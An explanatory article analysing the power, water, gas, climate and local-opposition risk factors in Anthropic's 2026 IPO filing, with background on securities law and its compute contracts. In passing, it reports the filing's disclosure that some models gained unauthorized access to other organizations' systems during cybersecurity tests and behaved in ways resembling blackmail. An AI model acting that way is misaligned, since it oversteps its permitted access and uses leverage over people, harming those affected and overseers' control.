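# Data-center power, water and climate risks in Anthropic's IPO filing

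## The filing, the law of risk factors, and how Anthropic gets its computing power

Anthropic, PBC is the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. On October 26, 2026, it filed publicly to sell shares for the first time, using Form S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before such a sale. An S-1 contains a prospectus, which describes the company to investors, and a large part of any prospectus consists of warnings. Among other risks, Anthropic warned that scarce electricity, the water needs of data centers, opposition from nearby residents, climate change and new regulation could raise its costs, slow its growth and harm its reputation.

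Readers need some knowledge of securities law to interpret those warnings, because the law shapes what companies warn about and how they phrase it. They also need to know who builds and powers the data centers that Anthropic uses, because an electricity shortage hurts a company that rents chips by the hour differently from one that has promised to pay for a building and its gas supply for twenty years.

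### From confidential draft to listing

Anthropic first sent the SEC a confidential draft of its filing on June 1, 2026. In its notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said that the draft gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review, and that it had not yet set a price or number of shares. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that files confidentially must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where managers present the company to investors.

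Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the date on the cover page, and announced the filing the same day (Anthropic, 2026). A *Fortune* article by Hong (2026), *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, mistakenly dates the public filing to September. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2 and a further amendment on November 10. By then the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

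Demand was higher than that. On November 18 Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and increased the number for sale to 980 million. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* puts the sale at $81.34 billion, and Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, called it the biggest initial public offering of all time. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 under the ticker ANT. Anthropic did not necessarily receive the full $81 billion, since the October cover page provided for existing stockholders to sell shares alongside the company and keep their own proceeds.

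The S-1 of October 26 was a preliminary document. Its cover page carries the usual notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and some of it, including the spending figures, changed in the following weeks. Press accounts of "the filing" quote from at least three versions. The most important date legally is November 18, when the SEC declared the registration statement effective, which permits the sale. The declaration does not mean that the SEC has confirmed that the contents are true, and the cover page states that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense.

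### What a risk factor is in law

Companies must publish risk factors under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. They must discuss the material factors that make their shares "speculative or risky", give each risk a descriptive heading, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages listing risks that could apply to any company.

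In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on the event's probability weighed together with its magnitude. An unlikely event with severe effects can therefore be material, as can a likely event with moderate ones, so readers cannot infer an event's probability from the presence of a warning about it.

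Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitted a material fact that the rules call for or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the sale. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, and usually do not have to prove that they read the document. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company has no such defense and is liable even for honest errors, but it can argue that the buyer already knew the truth or that the share price fell for some other reason. A buyer can recover at most the offering price, here $83 a share.

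The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies that are already listed a further protection for their forecasts. Under its safe harbor for forward-looking statements, a forecast accompanied by meaningful cautionary language generally cannot support a private lawsuit. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so a company selling shares for the first time has to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine developed by judges, under which sufficiently specific warnings can keep an optimistic statement from being misleading. Vague warnings do little good under that doctrine, which gives the company a second reason to make its warnings thorough and specific.

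These rules encourage a company's lawyers to include more risks, which makes filings longer. Leaving out a risk that later materializes invites lawsuits, while warning of something that never happens adds only a paragraph. Anthropic's first prospectus ran to 318 pages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who read it closely, found much of it pro forma and a good deal of it repeated many times.

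A risk factor is evidence that the company and its lawyers thought it prudent to warn investors. Anthropic can warn of water shortages without expecting them. But risk factors also contain statements about the present, which deserve more weight. Anthropic commits itself to very little by writing that a lack of power could delay its data centers. If it writes that it bears the fuel costs at certain planned sites, however, it is describing its own contracts, and it is liable under Section 11 if the description is materially wrong.

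The phrasing can cause legal trouble when the thing a company warns about has already happened. The leading rulings come from the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic is based. *In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned Google+, Google's failed social network. In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had let outside developers reach private profile data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept the discovery quiet and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures as something that could occur. The court let the shareholders' claims over the two reports go forward, reasoning that a warning that presents a risk only as a future possibility can mislead if it has already happened.

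The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023), holding that a company can mislead by presenting improper access to user data as hypothetical when it has already occurred, even if the damage is still unknown. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had warned that such access could harm its business. According to the complaint, the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained and misused user data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to the business and that no harm had yet appeared when it published the report, but the court rejected this argument. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it, which left the decision standing.

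Both cases arose under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs periodic reports and requires shareholders to also show intent or recklessness, and in each the court decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed. Other courts have been more lenient toward companies. In a 2015 ruling about the restaurant group Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors read cautionary statements as information about future harms and would be unlikely to infer that nothing had yet gone wrong. Still, the question of whether wording misleads is much the same under either statute, and under Section 11 shareholders do not have to show intent. A warning that local opposition *could* delay a data center is unobjectionable if no site has met any, but it is open to attack if opposition had already held up an important site by November 18, 2026 and Anthropic did not disclose it.

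### Gigawatts, grid connections and on-site power

Compute is the industry's word for the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Buyers pay for it by the chip or by the hour, but data-center builders tend to measure it in electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. The usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, which measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. A campus that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

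Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 GW in 2025, rising to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Running 15 GW at full load all year would use about 131 TWh, roughly 3% of current US electricity consumption. Actual use would be lower, since chips do not always run at full load and buildings do not always open on schedule.

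A data center can get its electricity from the grid or generate its own. Using the grid requires interconnection, which is the approval and construction needed to connect a large user or a new power plant to the network. Before connecting a data center, the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and it may have to build more of them. Anthropic said in the November 2 amendment that grid connections, transmission projects and new power sources can each take years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026).

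Behind-the-meter generation, meaning power made on the customer's side of the utility's meter, avoids some of that wait. It is usually located at the data center and currently runs mostly on natural gas. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that developers had 110 GW of on-site gas projects under way in October 2026, up from 20 GW the summer before. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts planned gas capacity at 177 GW for data centers that secure dedicated power instead of relying only on a utility. Much of this capacity will probably never be built. A plan costs little, and Latitude Media quotes Sheldon Kimber, who runs a power developer that Google acquired, as saying the pipeline is crowded "largely with trash." Still, the shift toward on-site power is clear enough, and Anthropic is moving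 the same way.

### How Anthropic gets its compute

Until now Anthropic has mostly bought compute from cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out the chips inside them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, having earlier agreed to buy several gigawatts of capacity from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. In a later issue, Parekh, drawing on press accounts of the draft prospectus, put the commitments at $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that these three suppliers are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and that Anthropic warned they might put their own need for chips first.

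Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, a rocket company that develops its own AI models, under deals that Forlini values at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. As with the cloud providers, the supplier chooses the site, arranges the power, owns the land, and holds the permits and utility contract. If the site opens late, Anthropic has less compute than it planned for and may lose sales.

Under its newer strategy, which the filing calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures space in dedicated data centers through one set of contracts and leases the chips for them through another. Hong reports from the filing that Anthropic separates the two because data centers take longer to arrange than chips but account for a smaller share of the total cost. Anthropic therefore commits to the building early and delays the larger expense, the chips, until it has a better idea of how much compute it needs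 and what kind. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a building leased now can take whichever chips suit its needs when the building is ready. Anthropic told investors that its first facility of this type opened in 2026, and it named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations.

Both layers appear in other companies' accounts. For the buildings, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to a July filing by the developer TeraWulf, which is to deliver the space across 2027 and 2028. For the chips, the same newsletter describes a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's processors and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees.

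Under Anthropic Direct, according to Forlini, partners secure the real estate and power and continue to manage the facilities, so some press accounts are imprecise in describing it as Anthropic building its own data centers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, will own and fund a set of new US sites while Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic's financial figures are consistent with this arrangement. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, points out that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

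Even so, Anthropic Direct exposes the company much more directly to the risks of power and location, as the contract terms that Global Data Center Hub found in the filing show. Some power and data-center agreements run for an initial 20 years, with payments that rise annually. They include take-or-pay terms, which oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses what it has reserved. At some planned sites with on-site gas generation, Anthropic also pays for the fuel, with no cap, so its costs rise with the price of gas. Under a fixed-price cloud contract, the supplier would bear that increase, at least until renewal. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one landlord's power-purchase contract.

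Committing to buildings first protects Anthropic from a shortage of space, but the company takes on long obligations when a project is most exposed to refused permits, late transformers and local opposition. The chip leases with Broadcom last five years, while a 20-year power contract will outlast several generations of chips, and neither party can know what the fourth generation will need. Dedicated sites are also easier to link to Anthropic. Residents who object to a large cloud campus will usually name Amazon or Google, but if a campus has a single tenant, they can name that tenant. This could harm Anthropic's reputation, a risk the company has warned about.

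The older arrangements also carry risk. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in its November 2 amendment Anthropic gave a figure of $213.8 billion for capacity that depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that is subject to termination rights. The figure shows how much of the planned capacity still depends on other parties, but it cannot serve as a measure of local or electrical risk because it does not separate a missing building permit from a failed bond sale.

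### The spending commitments

Totals for Anthropic's spending commitments vary widely, largely because the first public filing did not contain one. The October 26 prospectus had "more than $" followed by empty brackets where the total belonged, so readers added up the parts themselves. Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz, two days after the filing, reached roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at June 30, the $321.4 billion of leases not yet begun and about $245 billion of obligations added after that date. These come to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warned that the categories overlap and should not simply be added.

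Anthropic supplied the missing total in its amendments. On November 2 it gave a figure of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and the company expected to incur $447.5 billion before December 31, 2030. (Hong writes "before 2030", which is a year too early.) In the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the total was $900.9 billion, an increase of $5.5 billion in eight days. Of the new total, $70.7 billion was due in the same twelve months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Mowshowitz's $800 billion was an estimate from incomplete figures, so the difference between it and these totals is not an increase in the same sense.

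About half of the $900.9 billion is due after 2030, and nearly all of that half is spread over the years to 2045. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following year. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing to cover its compute bill from sales, although it also had $131 billion in hand before the offering. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. Arranging too little sends customers to competitors, while arranging too much could leave the company unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Some of the agreements require Anthropic to pay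 even for capacity it doesn't use.

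## What the filing says about power, water, climate and local opposition

Anthropic's warnings about electricity, water, climate and local opposition are a small part of the filing's risk section. That section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even so, Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

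The warnings about power and its side effects appear in several parts of that section. Some concern the supply of compute, and others concern regulation or the company's reputation. In nearly all of them, Anthropic either pays more for its compute or gets less than it needs and loses sales.

### Electricity, equipment and gas

The filing's broadest warning is about electricity. *Anthropic Filing Reveals Concerns Over Data Center Pushback* (Raimonde, 2026), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, quotes the warning. Anthropic says that failure to secure adequate power, government restrictions on supply, or significant increases in the cost of energy and regulatory compliance could "adversely affect our cost structure" and "limit our ability to scale our compute infrastructure". This would in turn hold back the development of its models and its service to customers.

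Even a finished data center can't operate until it has electricity and, at many sites, water for cooling. Anthropic warned that "delays in securing energy, water, and other critical services" could "further slow the pace" at which new compute becomes usable. Heatmap's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) presents this warning as representative of the company's concerns. A site short of water may be able to use another form of cooling, but the alternatives usually need more electricity, so a water shortage can worsen a power shortage.

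Anthropic's results give some idea of what a lack of compute costs. The November 2 amendment added figures for the third quarter of 2026, when the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

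The $5.0 billion is the full price of that compute, including an unknown extra cost for buying it at short notice. Late power connections may not have caused the shortage. Mills notes that Anthropic admitted it had underestimated its compute needs. But a late connection would leave the company with the same choice between renting expensive replacement capacity and turning customers away.

Anthropic also depends on power plants and transmission lines that other companies build. It wrote that their construction is "capital-intensive and exposed to labor shortages, supply chain disruptions, permitting delays" and several financial risks, including tariffs and changes in interest rates. The owners of plants and lines borrow much of the cost at the start and recover it over decades, so higher interest rates raise the price of the electricity. Heatmap connects the passage to the debate in Washington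 over permitting reform, which is partly about making transmission lines easier and cheaper to build. Anthropic has little control over these risks. If a utility finishes a line two years late, the data center that needs it has to wait or find another source of power.

Electrical equipment is also scarce. Hong reports that Anthropic warns buyers can wait years for transformers, turbines, generators and substations, whose manufacturers have limited capacity and face tariffs and rising prices. A large data center needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, whether its power comes from the grid or from generators on site. Behind-the-meter generation can let a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection, but the developer still has to wait for turbines or engines.

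Anthropic said that data centers increasingly rely on natural gas, but regulations make on-site generation feasible only in some places, so operators concentrate there. "We expect increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply", the company wrote, and also for pipeline space. According to Hong, it warned that volatile prices could threaten its expansion. When the pipelines into an area are full, buyers there compete for limited deliveries, and the local price can rise well above the national one. Anthropic is directly exposed to these prices at the sites where it pays for the fuel, and its own demand adds to the competition.

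### Regulation and public opposition

Anthropic wrote that environmental standards for power generation "continue to evolve", partly because of changing government priorities and "shifting public and political views regarding climate change" and different sources of power. This wording covers changes in either direction. A stricter government could require expensive pollution controls on gas generators, while one hostile to renewable energy could delay wind and solar projects. Anthropic's 20-year power agreements last as long as five presidential terms, so a single site could face both.

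Anthropic was more direct about local opposition. It wrote that data center development "has prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over the environment and the use of land and water. Opponents can stop or slow a project by persuading a county board not to rezone the land, pressing a state agency to refuse an air or water permit, or suing after the developer has obtained the rezoning and the permit. Tiarsmith (2026), in *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk*, cites an Oxford economist who thinks the biggest threat to Anthropic's ambitions comes from county zoning boards and town halls in Ohio, Texas and Georgia, rather than from Washington.

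Electricity bills are a separate source of opposition because they affect people who live far from any data center. Raimonde reports that Anthropic warns its efforts to secure power may face regulatory hurdles if people perceive that its activities are affecting utility costs or the environment. State regulators set the prices that regulated utilities charge their customers for electricity. In many states they also approve the special contracts and new power lines that a large data center needs. If customers blame data centers for higher bills, regulators come under pressure to reject a contract or demand better terms. Because the warning is about perception, it would still apply if Anthropic paid every cost it caused.

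Anthropic described its brand as "subject to heightened scrutiny" over its perceived effects on society, the environment, labor, health and safety. A damaged reputation could lose it customers, such as companies that have their own climate targets and can choose between several AI suppliers. It could also make building permits harder to get, since residents of one county can read about a dispute in another.

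Anthropic also warns about environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards, which some investors use to judge companies. It wrote that it "may face increased scrutiny" from "the investment community and the local communities in which we operate". Companies can face ESG criticism both from investors who want them to do more about their emissions and from the many Republican politicians who attack them for trying. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), a Bloomberg article that *Fortune* carried in August, reports that pressure from investors has become much weaker. Funds focused on ESG or environmental themes attracted about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Large institutional investors have "kind of pulled away" from pressing companies on sustainability, according to Amanda Urquiza, a partner at Wilson Sonsini,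 one of the law firms on the cover of Anthropic's S-1.

On November 18, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that researchers and investors were raising concerns about Anthropic's ESG risks. The company priced its shares above the advertised range the same day, so these concerns evidently did little to reduce demand.

### Extreme weather and the hope of help from AI

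Physical climate risk is the risk of loss from the weather effects of climate change, such as heat, drought, storms and wildfire. Raimonde reports that Anthropic included the possible effects of extreme weather among its risks, and Heatmap's headline mentions California wildfires. Several of these dangers can affect a data center at once. In a heat wave, its cooling system needs more power when households are also using more air conditioning, and a drought may reduce the water supply at the same time.

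Wildfires probably threaten Anthropic's offices and staff more than its compute. The company is based in San Francisco, while the best-known sites that supply its compute are in Indiana and Tennessee. California utilities sometimes shut off power lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting fires, and these shutoffs can close offices far from any fire.

In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI as a way to help fight climate change, which Heatmap describes as "one big opportunity". Any such help would have to come from how people use the models, for instance to design batteries or manage power grids, and would not reduce the risks at the data centers. Investors would probably struggle to hold Anthropic to this hope, because courts usually treat vague optimism as "puffery", on which no reasonable investor relies.

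### Facts, forecasts and possibilities

The table sets out the warnings with the type of statement that Anthropic made in each case.

| Risk | How it would reach Anthropic | Consequence named | Figure given | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late energy or water supply | Finished data centers wait for service | New compute becomes usable more slowly | None | Possibility ("could") |
| Slow, costly plants and power lines | Other companies run late or over budget | Delays, cost overruns and trouble with financing | None | Present fact about the industry |
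| Scarce electrical equipment | Long waits for transformers, turbines and generators | Constraint on expansion | "Years" only | Present fact about the industry |
| Competition for gas | Data centers concentrate where rules allow on-site power | Contest for gas and pipelines; volatile prices | None | Forecast ("we expect") |
| Changing environmental standards | Rules for power sources shift with politics and opinion | Higher costs, limits on growth | None | Present fact, with possible costs |
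| Controversy over land and water | Residents and officials object to sites | Regulatory scrutiny | None | Present fact about the industry |
| Perceived effect on utility bills | Regulators respond to public anger | Obstacles to securing power | None | Possibility ("may") |
| Scrutiny of the brand | The public judges Anthropic by its perceived effects | Closer scrutiny | None | Present fact about Anthropic |
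| ESG expectations | Investors and communities question its activities | Closer scrutiny | None | Possibility ("may") |
| Extreme weather and wildfires | Heat, drought, storms or fire interrupt operations | Physical disruption | None | Possibility |

None of the quoted warnings includes a figure in megawatts, gallons or dollars. Anthropic gives figures elsewhere in the filing for related commitments, such as its guarantee of a landlord's power contract. But an investor can't use the warnings to calculate what a year's delay at a 1 GW site would cost, or how much a rise in gas prices would add to Anthropic's expenses.

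Most of the filing's statements about present conditions describe the industry as a whole. Anthropic acknowledged that data centers have caused controversy, which informed investors already knew, but the power and water warnings quoted in the press don't identify any site where residents have opposed one of its own projects. Anthropic was more specific about cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during these tests, and described what one model did with the access. A comparable disclosure about data centers would have included the county, the number of megawatts and the length of the delay.

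The statement that Anthropic "may face" scrutiny from local communities is probably the wording most exposed under the Ninth Circuit's Alphabet and Facebook rulings on risks that have already materialized. On November 20, two days after the registration took effect, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026) reported that a filing for a planned project in regional Australia, with Anthropic as its main tenant, showed overwhelming opposition.

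A lawsuit over that omission would still face difficulties. Anthropic warned of *increased* scrutiny, which implies some already existed, and said that data centers had prompted controversy. The shareholders would also have to show that the opposition was known or discoverable by November 18, and that a single Australian site was material to a company planning for more than 15 GW.

Anthropic commits itself to more by writing "we expect" than it would by writing "could", because it is stating what it believes. Nobody would sue over the forecast if gas turned out to be plentiful at every site. But if the price rose sharply, Anthropic could point out that it had told investors to expect competition and had explained why.

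### What the amendments changed

The main changes Rijo reports from the November 2 amendment concern Anthropic's finances and AI safety. Anthropic added its third-quarter results and the missing total for its spending commitments, and raised the figure for its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion. It also added a warning that its models might "imminently" accelerate AI research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy.

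Anthropic's first public filing included the gas warning. Collins (2026) wrote about it the next day, October 27, in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, and Hong quoted the passage on competition for gas two weeks later.

### How people read the warnings

Reports that Anthropic would warn about public hostility began two months before the filing. CNBC published the story on August 21, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* recounts that CNBC's unnamed sources said the prospectus would treat the public's dislike of AI and data centers as a "key risk factor", in CNBC's words.

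The story came out of Anthropic's preliminary meetings with possible investors in San Francisco. They repeatedly asked Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, about competition, the effect of open models on profit margins, and what would happen if data-center construction slowed. The last question was about revenue as much as cost. 杨's *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* explains that an AI company's income depends directly on its computing capacity, so a slowdown in construction could weaken Anthropic's growth.

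CNBC's sources were right that the warning would appear, though it is harder to judge whether it is "key" in a section of 69,800 words. On the day of the filing, Mills focused on the warnings that AI could endanger humanity and that models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and did not mention opposition to data centers. Bloomberg and Heatmap examined the filing's statements about power and the environment.

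Heatmap found the word "energy" 14 times in the risk section, or about once every 5,000 words, and "climate" or "climate change" four times, or about once every 17,000. The counts are some indication of emphasis, but they understate how much Anthropic wrote about power, because the passages on gas competition and on building transmission lines do not contain the word "energy". The climate count includes at least one sentence about politics, which concerns shifting views of climate change and power sources.

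Worland drew a similar conclusion from the amended filing after the shares had begun trading, writing that Anthropic was relying on gas to expand without saying much about the climate consequences. The quoted warnings support this reading. They treat gas mainly as something that may be expensive or hard to get, and climate change as a cause of bad weather and new rules. They mention Anthropic's own contribution to climate change when describing how regulators, investors and the public may react.

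### Risks to investors and risks to the public

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects to this way of counting. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the prospectus covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He says it omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else and the question of whether shareholders might eventually have to pay for it. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which could draw on a register of 103 AI risks he has assembled with Oxfam.

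His examples come from how AI is made and used, such as a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material and a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged the wrong person, but his argument also applies to data centers. A family whose electricity bill rises by $20 a month loses that money whether or not anyone connects the increase with Anthropic. In the filing, the increase is a risk only if people see the connection and regulators act on it. Similarly, noise, generator exhaust and a falling water table count only if they lead to a refused permit, a lawsuit or bad publicity.

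A prospectus exists to inform investors, as Chakravorti accepts when he writes that its job was to tell those who put up the money "what could go wrong for them." A long account of harms to other people would make the risks to the shares harder to find. On data centers, the filing also partly answers his question about who eventually pays, since its warnings about utility costs, permits and reputation describe how harm to the public can end up costing shareholders money. His objection is therefore stronger as an argument for a separate document about those harms than as a criticism of the prospectus.

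Anthropic's legal form gives that case some support. Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". People who live beside a gas-powered data center seem to be among those materially affected, at least where Anthropic has arranged the site.

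Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted those interests. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A neighbor who owns no shares has no right to the report and cannot sue. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The kind of public statement he proposes could report each site's water use, pollution and any effect on local bills, even if these were too small to matter to a company worth $1.5 trillion.

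### The contrast with SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX went public earlier in 2026. Raimonde and Maxwell found that its prospectus hardly mentioned environmental concerns, although the company was moving gas turbines to its data centers as the sale approached. SpaceX later revised the document to name water scarcity as a risk, but did not address emissions, sustainability or other climate risks that might be material. According to Gizmodo, the prospectus mentioned the company's reliance on natural gas when discussing regulation, not public anger over pollution. The backlash it did warn of, from users or advertisers, concerned what its chatbot Grok might say or depict.

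Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale's business school, questioned why a company would discuss a large potential risk if it doesn't have to and its shareholders aren't asking. "What incentive do I really have to talk about it?" he said to Raimonde and Maxwell. Liability under Section 11 is one incentive, but SpaceX's example suggests that lawyers can differ on how much disclosure it requires. The two companies filed under the same law in the same year, so Anthropic had some choice in how much to write about power, water and local opposition, and it chose to write more than SpaceX did.

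The comparison does not show that Anthropic faces greater risks. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so a problem at a data center threatens a smaller part of its business. Anthropic wrote much more about nearly everything, and its public filing came later in the year, after investors had asked Rao about a slowdown in construction. Companies also adapt their prospectuses to what investors favor at the time. Raimonde and Maxwell recall that Lyft bought carbon offsets before its 2019 listing, and that Rivian's founder said in its 2021 filing that concern for the climate had inspired him to start the company. Both companies were selling shares when many investors rewarded companies for talking about the climate.

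Anthropic's longer list of warnings does not mean that its compute is cleaner, since some of it comes from SpaceX's gas-powered data centers in Memphis. Investors do not seem to have punished either company's approach to disclosure. Raimonde and Maxwell saw no sign that SpaceX's brief disclosures, or the heavy criticism of its Memphis sites, had hurt its offering. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price.

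## The $3.4 billion purchase of gas generators

In its filing, Anthropic warned that buyers can wait years for turbines and generators. About a month earlier, according to the *Financial Times*, it had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators that another company had already ordered. The newspaper called this the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. The deal would let Anthropic avoid much of that wait, but it would also increase its dependence on natural gas, another risk it warned about.

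### How Anthropic took over the orders

The seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, Texas, develops behind-the-meter power plants. It planned to own the plants and sell the electricity under long-term contracts. On February 3, 2026, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 megawatts of equipment in stock and expected more than 800 megawatts over the next 24 months. In March, Caterpillar (2026) announced a joint plan with OnePWR and a carbon-storage company, Vero3, to build a 500-megawatt gas plant that would capture its carbon dioxide and store it underground. OnePWR would build, own and operate the generators. Press accounts of the later sale don't mention this project, so its status is unclear.

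Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. OnePWR had placed the orders before the recent rise in prices, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026). Anthropic first intended to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September it took over the orders instead, along with the engineering and construction work needed to install the generators. It did not buy OnePWR, and none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic.

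The deal became public in late September, when the investment bank Piper Sandler published a notice saying that it had advised OnePWR on the $3.4 billion sale of its power-generation platform to an unnamed "frontier AI lab" (a developer of the most advanced models). The *Financial Times* identified the buyer as Anthropic on November 8, ten days before the company priced its shares.

Anthropic has not confirmed the purchase. Both companies declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. EconoTimes found no mention of OnePWR in the November 2 amendment, and no indication of whether the $895.4 billion of commitments includes the generators. Piper Sandler's notice establishes the seller, the price and the kind of buyer. The buyer's name and the 1.7 GW figure come from the *Financial Times*, which, according to Stan, cited one person with knowledge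 of the deal. The newspaper's report is probably right, since few AI labs could spend $3.4 billion on generators and the price, seller and month match the notice.

The $3.4 billion is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's total commitments, which makes it easier to defend leaving the deal out of the prospectus. However, it is seven times what the company spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Someone who read only the warning about scarce equipment would not have learned that Anthropic had apparently secured a large supply. But the omission made Anthropic look more exposed to the shortage than it was, so shareholders would struggle to argue that it had misled them into paying too much.

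### Why an AI company would buy generators

Under Anthropic Direct, the company's partners normally secure the power. Buying generators is a departure, which OnePWR's shortage of money may explain. If the orders had lapsed, Anthropic would have lost a source of electricity it was planning to use. With $131 billion in hand, it could afford to complete the purchase itself.

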